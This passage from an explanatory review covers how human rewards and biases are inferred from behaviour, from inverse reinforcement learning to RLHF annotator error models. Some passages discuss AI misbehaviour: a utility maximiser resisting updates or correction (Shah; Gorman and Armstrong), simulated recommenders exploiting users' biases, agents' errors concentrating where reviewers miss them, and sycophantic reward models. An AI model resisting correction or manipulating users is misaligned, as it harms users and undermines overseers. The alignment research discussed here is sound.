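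They then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by changing the reward. They started with the true reward function and fitted a bonus for driving on ice between cones, along with the noise, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

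This shows that a plausible change to the reward may not account for inattention, but it doesn't rule out that another reward could. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward of log π(a|s) for each action reproduces any policy π exactly under the Boltzmann rule. Such a reward would fit how often the driver takes each action in each square. It would miss only the consistency within a trip, which arises because the driver keeps the same objects in mind throughout.

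The final experiment used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Banerjee and colleagues picked scenes in which the driver had to give way, merge or change lanes. Exact planning was impractical, so they used a pretrained driving network and hid vehicles from it to imitate inattention. To keep the calculation manageable, they had each simulated driver notice exactly one other vehicle. Three biases determined which one, based on its direction from the driver, its heading, and whether the two vehicles were approaching each other.

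The researchers simulated 215 drivers, each making 80 nine-second trips (12 minutes of driving). The estimated biases closely followed the true ones, and more driving data improved the estimates only slightly. Inference for one driver took about three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of simulation on a larger computer.

The other vehicles in these scenes moved as they had in the recordings, but the drivers whose biases the method estimated were all simulated. The same model was used to generate their behaviour and to interpret it. The results therefore show that 12 minutes of driving would be enough if people's attention worked as the model assumes, but that assumption remains untested. Real drivers notice more than one vehicle and shift their attention during a trip. The method might also confuse a driver who sees everything but brakes late with one who ignores the car in front.

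The inverted reward isn't a problem while the reward is known. If the observer had to infer the reward too, the model would help rule out the inverted one, because it assumes that drivers always pursue their goals in the world as they see it. But the observer could still confuse not noticing something with not caring about it. A driver who crosses ice between cones may have overlooked the ice, or may not mind hitting cones. Watching the driver in a scene with a cone straight ahead and no ice would help the observer tell which. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to later work.

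### What economists have to assume

For decades, economists have studied when choices reveal both preferences and beliefs. Rawat and Rust report that, in general, choices don't reveal both unless the researcher adds restrictions from outside the data.

With ten states and two actions, a complete policy contains ten independent probabilities. These cannot determine the 201 unknowns the researcher wants to infer: 20 rewards, 180 independent transition probabilities in the person's beliefs, and a discount factor.

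The most common restriction on beliefs is rational expectations, the assumption that people believe the true transition probabilities. The researcher can estimate these from data and usually assumes a discount factor. That leaves 20 unknown rewards to infer from the policy's ten probabilities. If the researcher also knows the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor, ten unknown rewards remain and the policy determines them exactly. In a model of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the anchor is the option to stop reading, and the researchers set its reward to zero.

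A wrong anchor does not worsen the model's fit. Suppose a reader continues 73 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, this means continuing is worth 1 more than stopping. The researcher sets stopping to 0 and infers that continuing is worth 1. If stopping is really worth −0.5, continuing is worth only 0.5. Both versions predict the same 73 per cent. But if the reader is offered a new option worth 0.7, the researcher will wrongly predict that the reader will choose continuing more often than the new option.

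The rational expectations assumption also rules out the false beliefs that Gong and Zhang want to detect. To learn beliefs, economists can fix the reward instead. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis that assumes a server's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given some limits on the form of the beliefs, where a player serves then reveals how the player thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Algorithm 1 likewise uses known rewards to learn the planner.

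More varied observations can replace some assumptions. If the same person acts in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, and the observer knows those probabilities, the person's choices determine the rewards up to a constant. Observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factor as well.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no choices in which a person weighs two kinds of mistake. If a doctor's threshold for treating a patient is a 20 per cent chance of illness, the doctor must regard a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy would reveal nothing about this trade-off. The paper proves that uncertain decisions can identify preferences exactly, even for some people who decide suboptimally.

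These economic models assume that people maximise reward, apart from influences the researcher cannot see. This assumption rules out the inverted reward, so none of the results derives the sign of the reward from behaviour alone. If people have a bias that the model leaves out, the estimated rewards include its effects, as they do in inverse reinforcement learning.

### The methods side by side

The methods differ most in how far researchers have tested them on people. Only the studies by Ghosal and colleagues and by Gong and Zhang compared inferred rewards with participants' assigned goals or stated preferences.

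| Method | Parameters learned | Data needed | Tests on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted β (Ghosal and colleagues) | One noise coefficient per type of feedback | 20 responses per type, with known rewards | Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons |
| Named biases (Evans and colleagues) | Utilities, beliefs, discounting, type and noise | One to three walks, plus priors | People judged a fictional diner's behaviour |
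| GeReL (Gong and Zhang) | Reward weights and believed transition probabilities | Ratings of a robot, seven runs per person | 24 people in two groups |
| Inference budgets (Jacob and colleagues) | Goals and thinking time | Behaviour from many people | Human chess games, among other tasks |
| Boltzmann policy distribution (Laidlaw and Dragan) | Probabilities of whole policies | One episode, with a known reward | Predicted human behaviour, but did not infer rewards |
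| Attention-aware inverse planning (Banerjee and colleagues) | Three attention biases | 12 minutes of driving, with a known reward | None |

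## What learned biases could contribute to AI alignment

Shah began studying human biases because of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He told Filan that, at the time, he expected a superintelligent system to maximise expected utility. A utility function scores outcomes much as a reward function scores states, so on this view only the system's utility function was left to choose. Inverse reinforcement learning seemed the natural way to find one. But people's behaviour is biased evidence of what they want, and writing down every bias by hand looked hard, so he tried to learn the biases with a neural network.

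### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued in 2015 that modelling human error is the hard part of inferring goals. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was still wide open.

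A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes, so a machine that follows it does exactly as well as the person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's errors to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

Even the Boltzmann rule is an error model in this sense. In the earlier example with Q-values of 2 and 1, the person takes the better action 73 per cent of the time and averages 1.73. An observer who treats the rarer choice as a mistake can build a machine that always takes the better action and gets 2. The rule doesn't help the person who walks to work by slow route A every day, because the machine takes route A too.

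A machine with a poor error model could still outperform the person by calculating faster, or by using the inferred reward in places the person has never been. But it would treat the person's systematic mistakes as goals and pursue them more effectively than the person does. For example, if it assumed that a daily smoker who wants to quit was acting optimally, it would help them get cigarettes.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is good enough. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks a model of human imperfections is probably no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training can't supply one, because it rewards accurate predictions, and a model can predict a decision accurately without separating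 the good part from the bad part. This happened on a small scale in the gridworld experiments, where the runs that predicted behaviour best inferred nearly useless rewards.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Ambitious value learning is the attempt to infer, from human behaviour, a utility function that a highly capable system could safely maximise. The goal of narrow value learning is only to produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that the result will hold in unfamiliar situations. *Ambitious vs Narrow Value Learning* describes the standard for the narrow approach as doing at least as well as a human, plus the kinds of improvement that people would reliably recognise as such.

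Shah designed his method for the ambitious version, but he had lost confidence in it before the study came out. One reason he gave in an interview with Lucas Perry (2018), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, was that people's present behaviour is weak evidence of what they would want in a very different world. For example, if people could copy themselves as software and every copy had a vote, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Most people have never had to think about how to reconcile this with their belief in equality. A perfect model of how they plan would not help, because their lack of a judgement on this question is not a planning mistake.

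Perry asked whether the system could keep updating the utility function as people changed. Shah replied that a system maximising its current utility function has a reason to prevent the update, because after the update it would do worse by its current standard. It might also make irreversible changes before the update arrived. Giving the system several possible utility functions, with a probability for each, does not solve the problem either. Shah's overview *Future Directions for Ambitious Value Learning* (2018) points out that once such a system has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the remaining functions, which is again a single function.

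By 2019, Shah doubted that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly and then optimise them fully. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and learn more as they act. In December 2020, he told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" his method would matter for aligning very general AI systems.

Shah gave the example of asking an AI system to design a city. It might read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Inferring goals from behaviour would be much less than a fifth of the work. He thought that this kind of helpfulness was captured well by assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know them at the start. It therefore has reason to watch the person and to ask questions when the answers become relevant.

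Shah still saw some use for learned biases in narrow value learning, where they might help a machine outperform the person it learned from. In the Filan interview, he described a system that watches someone eat cake and wear a seatbelt. If it assumes the person is optimal, it may conclude that they want to avoid dying in a violent accident but don't mind dying from the health effects of cake. A system that models short-term bias could explain the behaviour more simply. Filan reasonably objected that people can care about their health and also enjoy cake, so eating it isn't necessarily a mistake.

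Shah had also become doubtful about methods that need a fixed structure, such as a world model that feeds a differentiable planner. For practical use, he still preferred models of specific biases, or extra information such as the rankings in T-REX. Supervised reward inference has no planner, and its later success on his own benchmark supports his doubts about fixed structure.

### The case for the ambitious version

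Supporters of ambitious value learning worry that a modest system won't be enough. A sufficiently capable machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and *Ambitious vs Narrow Value Learning* says it is unclear whether anything short of the most ambitious approach would let people use that ability safely. It adds, however, that the narrow approach probably goes further than it first appears. *Future Directions for Ambitious Value Learning* argues for aiming higher because companies will probably turn to unsafe systems that exceed human performance if safe ones only match it.

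*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) suggests that a system may need to know most or all human preferences before developers deploy it without restrictions. They will probably reach that point by trial and error, adding normative assumptions and observing the system's behavior. If the system becomes powerful before they finish, it may resist further corrections.

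This approach can work even if the inferred utility function is imperfect. Some researchers hope to find one that is good enough by studying how the brain makes decisions, or by assuming that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. Others want to limit the damage from errors. A quantilizer, for example, ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent, so it is less likely to choose an extreme action that scores well only because the utility function is wrong.

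Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can correct a system after it starts acting. If they can, an adequate first guess at the utility function may be enough, and a learned planner is one of several ways to improve it. Otherwise, the whole function has to be nearly right from the start. The gridworld experiments are weak evidence that this is achievable, because a high score mostly meant finding the best square.

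### Using a person's biases against them

A system that has learned a person's biases could use them to exploit that person. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that has learned only people's preferences must offer them something of value to achieve its goals, while one that has learned only their irrationalities can exploit them without giving anything in return. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) extends this claim to AI systems at every level of power and alignment.

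Their model is a website that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how a video matches preferences, such as its genre and storyline. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for preferences and five for susceptibility to tricks. If Δ_R is the distance between the user's preferences and the video's, and Δ_p is the same distance for tricks, the user watches the whole video with probability

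exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and gets a reward of 10 − 100·Δ_R² from watching it. Doing something else is worth zero, so watching is worthwhile only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated five video recommenders and averaged the results over 150 users. Four tried to get the user to finish the video. At the start, one of these knew nothing about the user, one knew only the user's preferences, one knew only the user's irrationalities, and one knew both. The one that knew both succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and gave users an average reward of about −2.4. The fifth recommender was aligned and always picked the video that best matched the user's preferences. Users finished about 46 per cent of its videos and got an average reward of about +3.

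Among the first four recommenders, the one given only the preferences did the least harm at first, and the one given only the irrationalities did the most. But all four learned from what users watched, and their results moved towards those of the recommender given everything.

The size of the harm depends on the chosen constants. A 77 per cent chance of watching implies a total squared distance of about 0.26. The model treats preferences and tricks symmetrically, so about half of that distance, 0.13, comes from preferences. This is only slightly above the break-even point of 0.1. If the break-even point were 0.15, the same videos would leave users a little better off, though still worse off than with the aligned recommender.

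The simulation is better evidence about a system's objective than about what it should know. Gorman and Armstrong describe the aligned recommender as omniscient too, so its advantage over the fully informed watch-maximiser comes from what it tries to achieve. Knowing about biases can even help a system that aims to benefit the user, as three invented videos show:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of watching | Reward if watched | Expected reward |
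|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, few tricks | 0.03 | 1.00 | 36% | 7 | 2.5 |
| Poor match, many tricks | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% | −5 | −4.1 |
| Good match, some tricks | 0.05 | 0.30 | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |

A recommender that maximises watching picks the second video, and the aligned one in the simulation picks the first. A recommender that maximised the user's expected reward would pick the third, but only if it had information about how the user responds to tricks. Some users might object to this use of their weaknesses, and the model does not penalise it.

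Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. This criticizes methods like Shah and colleagues', but Gorman and Armstrong's simulation mostly shows the danger of misusing what such methods learn. Algorithm 2 discards its planner before any machine acts on the inferred reward. The risk is that someone keeps the planner and combines it with the inferred reward to predict what a person will do in new situations, which would be valuable to a company that only wants clicks.

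Refusing to build such planners would give limited protection, since the recommender that started with no knowledge still learned to exploit users. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if nobody has given the agents a model of the reviewers.

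### Biased judgements of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's training usually assumes that annotators are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so if they share a systematic mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

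In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy, which is the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. They could reduce some of the simpler biases with a small amount of labelled data, but only after identifying them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models of human preference disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of tests on such features, and traced the problem to the training data. Comparing models with the majority can't detect mistakes that most people make.

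*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could cause such a shared mistake. Suppose annotators normally prefer response A 60 per cent of the time, which implies a reward difference of 0.41. If stress lowers that difference by 1, they prefer A only 36 per cent of the time. When half the labels come from stressed annotators, the average is 48 per cent, and the reward model scores B higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only increase the model's confidence in that ranking. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and has not measured the effect.

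### Learning the annotators' errors

The closest parallel to Algorithm 2 in this work comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison has a true answer, which may be a tie, and model each annotator with a table of error probabilities, such as the chance of reporting a tie when the first response is better. The method alternates between estimating the true answers from the tables and the tables from the estimated answers. It then trains the language model on the results, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

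This joint estimation has its own version of the inverted-reward solution. Suppose three annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time, ties are impossible, and A and B are equally likely beforehand to be the better answer. If all three choose A, the probability that A is better is 98 per cent. But if they are each wrong 80 per cent of the time, B is better with the same probability. Reversing both the true answers and the error tables leaves every prediction about the annotators' choices unchanged.

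Here, the assumption that most annotators are right more often than wrong replaces the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. The estimation settles on a local optimum, so starting from the majority's answers would favour the intended solution, much as starting from an optimal planner does in Algorithm 2. But the method can identify an annotator's errors only by comparing that annotator with others, so if everyone prefers longer answers for no good reason, it will treat longer answers as better.

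Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.65 for 227 annotators in one dataset. Their method raised a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2 to 77.1. Simply removing the comparisons annotators were least sure about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2, about half the gain. These win rates do not show whether the method found the true preferences. The method also learns the true answer to each comparison, whereas Shah and colleagues infer a reward function.

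A more common error model gives each annotator a separate β. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes β as a real number, with larger values for annotators whose choices follow the reward more closely. Researchers who learn β along with the reward have to keep it positive to exclude the inverted reward, so they assume that no annotator systematically prefers the worse response.

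*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses extra labels to learn both the average reward for each response and how much that reward varies. Comparisons alone cannot separate the two. For example, an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 predicts the same 84 per cent preference as a difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators also say whether each response meets two fixed standards of quality. These labels partly serve the same purpose as the known rewards in Algorithm 1.

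Other researchers model what the annotator believes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) discuss a simulated robot hand that annotators praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A standard method learns that people like the hand to be in front of the ball. A researcher who knows that the annotator believed the hand had grasped the ball can correctly count the praise in favour of grasping. Lang and Forré prove under what conditions such beliefs are varied enough to determine the annotator's values, but they take the model of beliefs as given. They also show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and its beliefs are varied enough. They suggest building this broader model from a large pretrained AI model but have not yet tried to do so.

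It may be easier to reduce people's errors than to model them. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators judge an AI system's advice after seeing its simulated consequences, so that they depend less on their predictions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's choices fit the formula the algorithm already assumes.

For work that people cannot fully check, *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers debates between AI systems in which humans answer only some of the smaller questions involved. Asking the same question repeatedly can remove random errors but not systematic ones, so the proposal assumes that people do not get too many questions wrong, though it is not known which ones. This assumption is similar to the limit ε on a demonstrator's losses, except that it limits the number of wrong answers.

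All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to discover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this assumption holds better for some tasks and annotators than for others, and that researchers have no good way to tell which. If an annotator has no stable preference between two responses, a better model of the annotator's errors cannot recover one.
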